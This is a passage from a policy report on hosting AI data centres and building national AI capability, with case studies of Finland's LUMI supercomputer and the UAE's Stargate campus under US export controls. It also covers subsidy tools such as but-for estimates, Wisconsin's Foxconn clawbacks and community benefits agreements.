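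Poro and Viking are now only of historical interest. In 2025 AMD's Finnish team and TurkuNLP released Poro 2, which they built by adapting Meta's open Llama models instead of training a model from scratch. In a larger European project, OpenEuroLLM, about 20 universities, companies and computing centres are building open models for all the EU's official languages. It started in 2025 and should run until early 2028. In Kajaani, the LUMI AI Factory helps companies and researchers use the public machines.

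### What stayed in Finland and what left

The sale can look like a success for Finland. People who had learned to train large models kept their jobs, and AMD gained a reason to do research in Helsinki. The previous owners also got money they could invest in new companies. Peter Sarlin, who co-founded Silo AI, has since backed NestAI, a Finnish company that develops AI for defence and other physical systems. Nokia and the state investment company Tesi led a €100m investment in NestAI in 2025. Taiwan got the same kind of spillover when staff left ITRI to start or run other firms.

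The acquisition can equally be seen as a loss. Silo AI was one of the few European companies able to train large models, and AMD, an American company, now decides what its staff work on and keeps the profit. The team learned to use AMD's chips on a machine that European taxpayers had paid for, and AMD had already been paid for those chips when it bought the company. AMD could also close the Finnish office, as Intel could close its design centre in Costa Rica.

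LUMI explains only part of Silo AI's $665m price. The company was already five years old when the supercomputer opened, and its clients included large companies such as Philips and Unilever. Finnish universities had trained many of its staff. Still, a buyer's willingness to pay for a team is better evidence of skill than the number of people who took a course.

The outcome so far is good for lasting skills but much weaker for domestic industry, since the best-known Finnish company to train models on LUMI became foreign-owned only two years after the machine opened. Public ownership of the computers gave Finland no say in the sale, because the grant of computing time did not come with shares. Gulf governments, by contrast, own some of the companies that build their models.

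But AMD could not buy LUMI, which EuroHPC still owns, or TurkuNLP, which is still part of a public university, and the open licences on Poro and Viking remain valid.

### Gains to the towns and gains to the country

Silo AI was based in Helsinki and TurkuNLP in Turku, both more than 500 km from Kajaani by road. The clearest gains in skill therefore went to cities that already had universities and technology companies. Kajaani got construction work, a few operating jobs, some waste heat and a better reputation.

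LUMI may have helped Kajaani most through its reputation. Salla Ventonen told the local research centre CEMIS that the town had struggled to attract data centres until LUMI made it credible. The Icelandic operator Borealis now has a data centre in the same former mill, and the British trading company XTX Markets chose the town for its own site. In September 2026 Google added Kajaani to its plans. However, Google also chose the small municipalities of Muhos and Vaala, which have no supercomputer, so land and electricity probably mattered more to the company.

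Google (2026) plans to spend at least €13bn in Finland in 2027 and 2028, including an expansion at Hamina. It expects this to add €3.6bn a year to Finnish GDP, or €7.2bn in total. The finance ministry estimates that only 20 to 30 per cent of the €13bn, or €2.6bn to €3.9bn, will pay for Finnish production, according to Kaleva's *Googlen Suomi-sijoituksissa on aimo annos optimismia* (2026). The ministry expects some further effects as that money circulates, but these would have to be very large for the total to reach Google's figure. The ministry's estimate is similar to AMRO's for Malaysia, where about 30 per cent of the value added stays in the country.

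Public ownership makes little difference to this. The American company HPE supplied LUMI for about €144.5m, or 72 per cent of the total cost. That left at most 28 per cent for Finnish builders and everyone else, so the gain from LUMI comes from its use.

Google's job forecasts also need careful reading. *Google will invest €13bn in four Finnish data centre sites* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports more than 37,000 jobs during construction, about 16,000 of them in building work, and 7,000 continuing jobs afterwards. If each of the four sites had as many staff as Hamina has today, they would employ 1,600 people in total. Most of the 7,000 continuing jobs must therefore be at suppliers and other businesses. Matti Roitto, a researcher at Finland's Industrial Union, told the news agency STT, whose report Kaleva published, that even Google's estimate of direct jobs was too optimistic.

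The plan does include some training. Google will offer AI courses to more than 4,400 workers and prepare 100 students for data-centre careers, according to Koley (2026), in *Google deepens its commitment to Finland with a €13 billion investment*. It will spend €31m on the four host communities over four years, about 0.2 per cent of the investment. Koley also reports that more than 600 Finnish companies supplied Hamina between 2023 and 2025. This work could matter more than the courses if some of the suppliers went on to win other customers, as Costa Rican suppliers did.

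The towns' tax revenue will be more modest than Loudoun County's, because Finnish municipalities tax land and buildings but not servers.

### Electricity and the new tax

Google has not said how much power the four sites will use. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44m per MW, €13bn would pay for roughly 340 MW of computing. Google has contracted for 629 MW of new wind power, which would average about 190 MW if the turbines ran at 30 per cent of maximum output. It will also buy power from the Loviisa nuclear plant for 22 years to help keep the plant open. This could preserve supply that Finland would otherwise lose, but it adds no new capacity now. Water is a smaller problem, at least in Hamina, where Google cools its servers with seawater.

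Finland used to tax electricity for large data centres at the same low rate as industry. In April 2025 the government proposed raising the rate for data centres and mines from 0.05 to 2.24 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Finland Floats Hike in Electricity Tax for Data Centers, Mines* (2025). For the earlier example of a 100 MW site, the increase would be:

709 million kilowatt-hours × €0.0219 = €15.5m a year

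This is more than twice what Virginia's new electricity tax would cost the same site. XTX said it was reviewing its planned €1bn investment, Computer Weekly reported. In November Google paused its Finnish expansion over the proposal (Kavanagh, 2025, *Google pauses Finland expansion over government proposal to raise tax*).

Parliament passed the change for data centres the next month, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. Google announced its €13bn plan ten weeks later. The companies' threats may have been partly a bargaining tactic. But the government plans a tax credit for data centres that meet certain conditions, according to the IEA's *Lowering electricity tax level of class II*, so Google may never pay the full increase. If the conditions covered training or the use of waste heat, the credit could bring some local benefit in return for the lost revenue.

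### Public machines are small and age quickly

LUMI was the world's third most powerful supercomputer when it opened, but had fallen to eighth by late 2024. It draws 7.1 MW, less than 1 per cent of the electrical power for computing at Abilene.

The amount of computing needed to train a model shows the gap more directly. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, a word or part of a word:

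operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Poro had 34 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 2 × 10²³ operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in the same month that AMD agreed to buy Silo AI, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it took nearly 190 times as much computing as training Poro, and leading companies have since used much more.

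People can still learn useful skills on a smaller machine. ITRI's engineers trained on a chip process that was years behind the best American ones, and their successors caught up. But engineers who have only used a shared public machine will not have run one training job across a site the size of Abilene, so a company that does this work would have to teach them a good deal.

LUMI's replacement, LUMI-AI, should arrive in the second half of 2027. EuroHPC has ordered it from the French manufacturer Bull for €387.8m, and it will have about ten times LUMI's AI capacity, according to Helenius (2026), in *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*. It will use AMD chips, as LUMI does, so skills learned on LUMI should carry over. Nokia will supply part of the network, which gives a Finnish company a role in building the machine as well as in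 its use.

The whole project, including a quantum computer and user support, will cost €650m and use 23 MW, according to Hardware Compass' *LUMI AI Factory* (2026). That is less than 3 per cent of Abilene's computing power, but even a share of LUMI-AI is a large gain for a small country. Norway is paying 220m kroner for about 3 per cent of it, and this share exceeds the capacity of Norway's most powerful supercomputer, according to Digi.no's *Norge betaler 220 millioner for tre prosent av finsk superdatamaskin*.

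### AI Factories and gigafactories

The LUMI AI Factory is one of 19 that EuroHPC is setting up across Europe. Each combines access to a supercomputer for AI with free support for start-ups and small companies. Another 13 "antennas" offer support elsewhere. The programme extends what worked in Finland, where a small company and a university group learned on a machine that neither could have afforded.

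The EU next plans to build up to seven AI gigafactories, each with at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI Factories. The European Commission expects each to cost at least €4bn to €5bn, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Based on Epoch AI's cost figures, that amount would buy roughly 100 to 130 MW, about a seventh of Abilene's computing power.

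Gigafactories also differ from LUMI in that groups led by companies will build and operate them, while the EU and national governments will buy computing time. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) calls the public sector an "anchor customer" whose guaranteed demand is expected to attract more than €20bn of private money. Governments can reserve time for researchers and start-ups without paying for the whole site, but they would have less control than if they owned the machine and would have to keep paying for access.

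The chips will still come mostly from American companies. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

Progress has been slow. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reported that governments had committed only about €1bn when the tender opened in July 2026. EuroHPC moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (Economía Digital, 2026). Bidders often wait until the last days, so this was only weak evidence that they lacked interest. One of the tender's two parts closed on 3 December, but EuroHPC extended the other to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to approve their budgets. EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expects them to start operating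 within 18 months, so the first gigafactories are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028.

Finland has joined the group of countries that will buy computing time, and it may also host part of an AI gigafactory. Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and the Estonian energy-storage company Skeleton plan to bid for a gigafactory with connected sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. The Finnish site would be in Oulu, which has a long history in telecoms engineering, so local firms may be better prepared to supply it than firms in Kajaani were when CSC arrived. The partners' announcement gave no cost, capacity or opening date, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026).

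## The United Arab Emirates: hosting combined with state-owned AI firms

Finland paid for part of a public supercomputer, but it had no stake in the company that learned the most from using it. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has tried to own more of the process. Emirati companies with close ties to the state are paying for a huge AI campus, probably own its first chips, and help train the country's own models, but they need permission from the United States to buy the chips.

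The UAE hopes AI will diversify its economy and make it a technology hub, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study by the American think tank CSIS.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, during a visit by President Donald Trump, the US and UAE governments announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That is about six times the power that Abilene has for computing.

The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Microsoft, the Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala and the American investment firm Silver Lake each own part of the company.

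The first 1 GW of the campus is called Stargate UAE. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025) and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* explain how the companies have divided the work.

| Role at Stargate UAE | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Paying for the buildings | G42 |
| Constructing them | Khazna, G42's data-centre company |
| Supplying the chips | Nvidia |
| Owning the chips | Probably G42 |
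| Operating the data centre | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Using the computing | OpenAI |

Khazna began clearing land in June 2025. That December, Mubadala's chief executive said the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National (2025). The work took slightly longer. On 8 December 2026, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first two buildings, with a combined 200 MW, were complete.

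A complete building may still lack its computers. In November Epoch AI put the site's working capacity at zero and projected that both buildings would start operating in December, though its latest satellite image was a year old. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach the full 1 GW around January 2028, at a capital cost of $37.9bn. The other 4 GW is much less certain. G42 was discussing it with other American cloud companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*.

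More than 5,000 people were working on the site in December 2025. If the crew averaged 4,000 over 18 months, the first two buildings required about 6,000 job-years of work. Foreigners do almost all building work in the UAE and send much of their pay home, so these jobs benefit the country less than they would benefit Texas or Teesside. At the rate promised in Abilene, one permanent job for every 2 MW, the first two buildings would employ only about 100 people and the full 1 GW about 500.

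### Power and cooling in the desert

The full campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). If it drew 5 GW all year:

5 GW × 8,760 hours = 43,800 GWh

That is more than Ireland used in 2025, and slightly more than the UAE's only nuclear plant, Barakah, produces in a year. The two governments plan to use nuclear, solar and gas power. Supplying solar power at night takes very large batteries. The state energy company Masdar is building 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries to supply a constant 1 GW, at a cost of about $6bn.

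Desert heat makes cooling harder, but Heyes (2026), in *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale*, notes that Gulf states have enough oil and gas to run energy-intensive cooling instead of relying on a mild climate. They could also use desalinated seawater. At AMRO's rate for Malaysia, a 1 GW site with cooling towers would evaporate or drain 42m litres a day. Desalination takes roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 litres, so producing that much water would take only about 6 MW of continuous power. Supplying the water therefore depends mainly on building enough desalination plants, which the UAE has done for decades.

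### How the deal with Washington works

The US Department of Commerce controls exports of advanced American AI chips, and sellers need a licence to export them to most buyers in the UAE. The Emirati side has gained better access in stages, making commitments along the way.

| Date | What the Emirati side gave or accepted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to April 2024 | G42 drops Chinese suppliers and removes Huawei equipment | Microsoft invests $1.5bn in G42 and gets a board seat and audit rights |
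| May 2025 | A pledge to invest $1.4tn in the United States over ten years, and checks on who uses the computers | A framework for buying up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year |
| October 2025 | Specific plans for matching investment | First licences, worth several billion dollars, for American companies only |
| November 2025 | Security and reporting requirements | Approval for G42 to buy up to 35,000 chips |
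| July 2026 | Plans to let American officials monitor G42's computers | Purchases without a licence, which G42 can make only until April 2027 |

The first row comes from Fortune (2023) and TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The chip and investment totals come from Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. Each chip draws about 2 kW, including its share of rack and network power, so 500,000 chips a year would fill about 1 GW of capacity annually.

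**Matching investment.** The $1.4tn pledge averages $140bn a year, or roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual output. It covers many industries, and the UAE will own what it buys, so the pledge is an investment as well as a price for chips. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reports that Washington approved the first exports only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in America. Part of the money goes to Stargate's American data centres. Most governments in the earlier cases offered tax breaks to attract investors, whereas the UAE is paying for the buildings at home and helping to finance data centres in the investors' own country.

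The first licences for Nvidia chips went to companies such as Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). G42 got none. It responded that it had the security to own advanced chips itself, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. The next month, G42 received approval for 35,000 chips, 7 per cent of the yearly maximum for the whole country.

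*Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that G42's approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42 must run the chips inside what it calls its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of rules and controls meant to stop anyone diverting chips or computing to China. An American official told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had also agreed to build a "common operating picture", a system that would let American policymakers check that nobody was using G42's computers in breach of export rules. The plan may have been less advanced than the official's statement suggested, because Bloomberg's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported in April that G42 and its partners were still exploring it.

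Only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers may use the campus's computing capacity, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The US and UAE governments also agreed to strengthen checks on customers' identities. An Emirati start-up may be able to rent computing time from one of these providers, but it has no right to any of the capacity.

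### The July 2026 rule

The Commerce Department greatly relaxed these controls in July 2026. Under the rule, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), three groups can receive advanced AI chips without a licence:

- UAE government agencies
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries, including OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon
- G42 and its cloud company Core42

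Others in the UAE still need a licence or must apply to join the list. The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or organisations that depend on government grants, so a publicly funded university might not qualify.

G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they have obtained a new one or become American companies. The American companies' approvals have no such deadline. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) note in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that separate restrictions on particular uses and users still apply even to approved buyers.

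The Commerce Department did not have to consult the public before it issued the rule, and could probably withdraw it just as quickly. American policy has already changed several times. The previous administration planned to cap the number of chips the UAE could buy, but the Trump administration dropped that plan in May 2025, according to a report by minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee.

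The deal is also politically contentious. At the February hearing, Democrats pointed out that a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun had bought 49 per cent of a Trump family cryptocurrency venture before the chip approvals. Jacob Helberg, the official testifying, rejected the suggestion of a connection, and TNW notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct. Still, a future Congress or president may be less willing to continue the arrangement.

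### What the UAE controls

If G42's approval lapsed, the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working, but G42 would need a licence to buy more, and the existing chips would become outdated over the next four or five years. The US government could act faster by cutting off parts and support, as it could in Britain. If OpenAI left, the UAE would still have the buildings, the power supply and probably the chips, but it would need a new tenant acceptable to the US government.

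G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority of the company to American investors, according to a Bloomberg report described by TNW. Another option is to set up a new company in the United States. G42 has not made a final decision and declined to comment. Either option might secure a steady supply of chips, but a majority sale would give up the national ownership that distinguishes the UAE from most other hosts. The UAE would still have sovereign compute in the sense that it was located there, but American shareholders would have more say over how G42 used it, and that use would be more subject to American law.

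The UAE has some influence in return, because American AI companies need money as well as electricity. OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services in the autumn of 2026, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20bn to $30bn, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). An Emirati fund that owned part of OpenAI would share in its profits, but a small stake would not let the fund decide where OpenAI trains its models or overrule an American export ban.

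### Emirati models and the machines behind them

Two public institutions do most of the UAE's own model research. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research body, makes the Falcon models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 models and worked with G42 and the American chip maker Cerebras on Jais, a family of Arabic models.

TII released Falcon 180B in 2023, only three years after it was founded. It trained this model from scratch on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips that it rented in Amazon's cloud. By the formula used earlier for Finland's Poro:

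6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion = about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

That is nearly 19 times as much computing as Poro needed. TII had the money to rent a large machine, so it did not have to wait for one at home.

The first Jais model also came out in 2023. Its developers trained it on Condor Galaxy 1, a computer in California that G42 had paid for. As in Finland, there was too little text in the national language, so they combined 116 billion tokens of Arabic with more than twice as much English and code. In 2024 they released further versions built on Meta's open Llama 2 models.

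In 2025, MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, the country's best-known reasoning model. It was based on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, even though G42 had removed Chinese equipment to satisfy Washington. MBZUAI then trained its own 70-billion-parameter model and used it for K2 Think V2, released in January 2026.

The models have performed well for their size, but some claims about them were exaggerated. MBZUAI said the first K2 Think matched models 20 times larger. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that some of the test problems were also in its training data, and that K2 Think did worse than a smaller open model from OpenAI when they compared the two fairly. TII reported in 2025 that its 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 matched open models about twice its size. That is useful for organisations that want to run a model cheaply, but the most capable models come from companies with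 far more computing power.

The UAE has shown that it can train models from scratch, which few countries of its size have done. It has less experience training them at home, because both Falcon 180B and the first Jais depended on American cloud companies or machines in America. Stargate UAE will not change this unless OpenAI or G42 sets aside part of it for local researchers. OpenAI's agreement on public services suggests that the Emirati government does not expect its own models to meet all its needs.

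### Citizens, foreign engineers and local firms

Only about one in ten of the UAE's residents are citizens, so the country can't build an AI industry of this size without foreigners. Private companies with at least 50 employees must fill 10 per cent of their skilled jobs with citizens by the end of 2026. This target is a poor measure of technical skill because it leaves nine in ten skilled jobs open to foreigners, and companies can meet it with citizens who work in sales or personnel rather than engineering.

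MBZUAI is the main attempt to train specialists in the UAE. It admitted its first graduate students in 2021 and its first undergraduates in 2025. Many of its students and professors come from abroad, including its president, Eric Xing, who previously taught at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. The university has said that most of its graduates stay in the UAE. This is encouraging, though foreign graduates who take a first job in Abu Dhabi may leave a few years later.

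Some of the people who trained Falcon left, and several of them founded Adaptive ML, an AI company with offices in Paris and New York. The UAE had paid for their experience, but much of the resulting business went to France and America. By contrast, most of the engineers who left ITRI joined Taiwanese companies nearby. The UAE's long-term residence visas for skilled foreigners should help it keep more of them, but it will also need enough other employers for them to join.

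The evidence of learning is better in construction. Khazna was already building a similar 100 MW data centre in Ajman, another emirate, and that project ran more than a year late. In November 2025 Epoch AI judged that the first Stargate buildings were three to six months behind Ajman but progressing faster. Khazna may have learned from Ajman, although Stargate also had more money and political support.

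G42 has also begun to work abroad. Core42 has rented 20 MW in a converted office building in Minneapolis, according to Bloomberg's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026), and G42 plans a supercomputer in India. G42 already manages three of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, according to Oneindia's *UAE G42 Receives US Approval For Advanced AI Chips*. This experience might allow G42 to keep Stargate UAE running if its American operators left, which most hosts could not do.

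### Whether money buys capability or only access

Supporters of the UAE's approach can point to its quick results. TII and MBZUAI were training large models within a few years of being founded, and G42, which had no licence in October 2025, was buying chips freely nine months later. State ownership also gives the country a share of the profit, whereas in Malaysia and Ireland most of the profit from data centres goes to foreign owners.

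TNW, however, argues that each of G42's concessions won it only temporary permission, and that the US government now considers who owns the company as well as where the chips go. Investment has not yet given G42 permanent access to the chips.

The UAE has bought some capability, mainly in people who can train models and build and run data centres. That capability depends heavily on foreigners who could leave and on new chips that Washington could refuse to supply. Taiwan also relied on foreign technology early on, but its contract with RCA specified how much training its engineers would get. The published terms of the UAE's deal are mostly about security, investment and access to chips.

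### What the war with Iran changed

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and another in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times.

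In April Iran's armed forces published a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map purportedly showing its location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also targeted. No damage to the campus has been reported.

The UAE has since been changing its plans, six people familiar with the project told Reuters. The first phase will continue with added protection, but the rest of the 5 GW will probably be spread across several sites around the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details.

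Spreading out the data centres would limit the damage from any one attack, but each site would need its own power lines, cooling and staff. Dispersal could also make the largest training runs harder, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. Inference is easier to divide between sites, since each user's request needs only a small number of chips.

Insurance is another cost, because ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage and an owner must buy separate cover or bear the risk itself. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the first 200 MW at $7.6bn. If war cover cost 1 per cent of that a year, an illustrative rate, the premium would be $76m. Electricity for the same site would cost about $118m a year at the American price used earlier, so a premium of that size would cancel much of the benefit of cheap energy.

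The attacks also weaken the British argument that computers at home are more dependable in a crisis. In the Gulf, the attacks damaged local data centres, and a government with a second copy of its systems abroad would have been better protected.

Yet the war seems to have helped the UAE get chips. The Commerce Department relaxed its export rules in July partly because the UAE supported the American campaign against Iran. But the UAE's alliance with Washington also gave Iran a reason to threaten the data centres that house the chips.

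## Policy tools that tie investment to local capability

The UAE could pay for its own data centres and hold shares in the companies that run them. Most host governments have less money, so they attach conditions to their help, such as requiring jobs in return for a tax break or new power plants in return for a grid connection. A condition is only useful if officials can measure whether the company has met it and the company loses something if it hasn't.

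### The price of a subsidised job

Politicians often divide a subsidy by the number of jobs a company promises. The result is too low, because some of the jobs would have come anyway. A better formula includes the but-for share:

cost per extra job = cost of the subsidy ÷ (jobs × but-for share)

The table applies this to a $100m subsidy for a site with 100 permanent jobs.

| But-for share | Extra jobs | Cost per extra job, cash grant | Cost per extra job, tax break |
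|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 | $10m | $9m |
| 30 per cent | 30 | $3.3m | $2.3m |
| 90 per cent | 90 | $1.1m | $0.1m |

For a single site, the but-for share is the probability that the company would not have built there without the subsidy, and the number of extra jobs is an average over many similar sites.

The last column is lower because a government can't lose tax from a site that would not have existed without the tax break. At a but-for share of 30 per cent, a $100m tax break gives up $70m that the government would otherwise have collected. A cash grant costs the full $100m whatever the share. If each job lasts 20 years, the grant costs about $167,000 per job-year at a 30 per cent share, more than twice what an operator in the earlier example earns.

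In *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018), the economist Timothy Bartik of the Upjohn Institute, an American centre for employment research, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies. He concluded that typical incentives decide between 2 and 25 per cent of companies' choices. At those shares, each extra job from the $100m grant would cost between $4m and $50m. Bartik also thought that many of the studies overestimated the share.

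His range covers incentives of ordinary size in many industries. Data-centre tax breaks can be far larger per worker, so they may influence more decisions than usual.

### Why evaluations disagree

Georgia has published two very different estimates of how much data-centre investment depends on its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment. Its 2022 evaluation assumed that 90 per cent of the investment would not have happened without the exemption, a figure known as the but-for share. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025) puts that share at 30 per cent.

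Georgia's first figure of 90 per cent came from Virginia's 2019 study, because Georgia's exemption was too new to have a record of its own, so the two states' figures were a single estimate. For the second evaluation, Justice and Shepherd had state records on 34 data centres that used or had applied for the exemption, and a national database of sites. Their statistical model also accounted for competing exemptions in neighbouring states, because an exemption attracts less when every neighbour offers something similar.

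For 2025, Justice and Shepherd estimate that the exemption cost Georgia $474m in state tax and that the investment it attracted returned $42m. They subtract one from the other and report a loss of $433m. But Georgia could not have taxed the 30 per cent of projects that would not have come. Counting only the other 70 per cent of the exemption gives a smaller loss:

($474m × 70%) − $42m = about $290m

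By the same method, the exemption would pay for itself only if about 77 per cent of the investment would not have come without it, close to the three-quarters required for Virginia's exemption.

Evaluations also differ in what they count as a benefit. Justice and Shepherd find that each dollar of revenue forgone through the exemption adds $2.86 to Georgia's economy, compared with $1.32 if the state spent the dollar on public services. Their evaluation can be cited for or against the exemption, which loses money for the state budget but adds to the state's output. Some of that output is profit that belongs to owners outside Georgia.

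A study commissioned by Ohio's chamber of commerce found $2.10 in state and local tax for every dollar forgone. At the other extreme, the campaign group Good Jobs First appears to assume a but-for share of zero, meaning that all the investment would have come without the tax break. When comparing two evaluations, it helps to check the but-for share first, then whose tax revenue each one counts.

### Job and pay conditions

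Georgia requires a company to create a minimum number of "quality jobs", which must pay at least 110 per cent of the county's average wage. The number of jobs required depends on the county's population.

| County population | Jobs required before 2022 | Jobs required now | Investment required now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30,000 | 20 | 5 | $25m |
| 30,000 to 50,000 | 20 | 10 | $75m |
| Over 50,000 | 20 | 25 | $250m |

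Lawmakers probably lowered the requirements in order to steer data centres towards poorer rural counties. Justice and Shepherd doubt that this approach reaches the intended residents, because research on other programmes found that such residents got only some of the new jobs, partly for lack of the right skills. Five jobs would also be too few to support a local training course.

The state can demand a performance bond of up to $20m, which the company forfeits if it invests less than it promised. A bond is easier to enforce than a demand for repayment, but the company does not forfeit it for hiring too few people. Texas law has the same gap for local tax agreements.

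Mississippi requires 20 jobs at 125 per cent of the state's average wage. Florida generally has no job requirement, and since August 2025 it has limited its exemption to sites with at least 100 MW of computing load. That rule favours the largest sites, which tend to employ the fewest people per megawatt.

Job conditions of this kind are easy to check against payroll records. These records show how many people work at a site, but not whether they have learned skills another employer would pay for.

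### Clawbacks and the Foxconn factory

A clawback makes a company repay a subsidy if it breaks its promises. Governments can avoid having to recover money by paying only after the company has hired workers and built its facilities, as Wisconsin did with the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn.

In July 2017 Foxconn announced a $10bn factory for display screens, with up to 13,000 jobs. It chose a site in Mount Pleasant, a village south of Milwaukee. Wisconsin offered about $3bn, or roughly $230,000 for each promised job, mostly in tax credits that it would pay in cash as Foxconn met yearly targets. The Upjohn Institute's *Typical business incentive policies need reforms to rein in costs* lists Foxconn's package among the "lavish" offers that led many people to question such deals.

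Foxconn never built the factory it had described. The state counted 281 eligible employees at the end of 2019, when the contract required at least 520, so it paid no credits for that year. In April 2021 the two sides agreed a new contract:

| | 2017 contract | 2021 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Up to 13,000 | 1,454 |
| Investment | $10bn | $672m |
| Maximum state support | About $3bn | $80m |
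| Support per job | About $230,000 | About $55,000 |

Foxconn's first payment under the new contract was about $29m. The state had therefore lost little in tax credits when the original plan failed.

Mount Pleasant and surrounding Racine County took a greater risk. They had borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars to buy land and build roads and water mains, and families had given up their homes, none of which a clawback could undo. A guarantee protected the local governments by requiring Foxconn, from 2023, to pay property tax as if its site were worth at least $1.4bn, whatever it built there.

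Microsoft began buying land in the area in 2023, including some originally meant for Foxconn. By September 2025 it planned to spend more than $7bn on two data centres. It expected to have about 500 permanent employees at the first and around 800 in total once both were open, which is 6 per cent of the number Foxconn had promised. Microsoft also supports data-centre training at a nearby technical college.

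The roads and water mains helped attract Microsoft to the site, so the public spending was not wasted. Foxconn still makes servers at a smaller plant in Mount Pleasant, and that plant may matter as much to local industry as the data centres.

### Community benefits agreements

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises a town money, jobs or limits on noise and water use, usually in return for permission, tax relief or political support. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, considers such agreements the least desirable way to set labour standards because each covers only one project, whereas zoning rules apply to every project of the same type.

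Few agreements are public. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, first described eight in *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, and its full comparison, *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), covers ten. Only the one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, is called a community benefits agreement. The others are mostly development or tax contracts that serve the same purpose, and parts of the one in St. Louis may still be under negotiation.

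All ten agreements in the comparison require the developer to obey the law, which it must do anyway. Nine cover taxes, reporting, remedies for a breach and transfers to a new owner. Eight include payments to the community, seven mention jobs, six cover water and five cover noise. None of the comparison's 15 headings is about local suppliers.

Payments are the easiest terms to measure. In Lancaster the developers must pay $20m into two funds, and a bank guarantees the money through a letter of credit. The agreement also limits water use to 20,000 gallons (about 76,000 litres) a day, which is less than 2 per cent of AMRO's estimate for a 100 MW site with cooling towers.

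Job terms are often much weaker.

| Place | What the developer agreed on jobs | Penalty for a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Warrenton, Missouri | 70 jobs over two phases, with average pay of at least $100,000 | Larger payments in place of tax |
| El Paso, Texas | 50 full-time jobs | Smaller tax rebate |
| St. Louis, Missouri | About 200 permanent jobs projected | Damages for hiring fewer people than agreed |
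| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | At least 15 employees per phase, with yearly reports | No specific penalty listed |
| Marysville, Ohio | About 50 jobs, as an estimate | None for jobs |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | A hiring plan, which the developers will write later | Depends on the plan |
| Pima County, Arizona | Projections, and a letter about local union labour | None for jobs |

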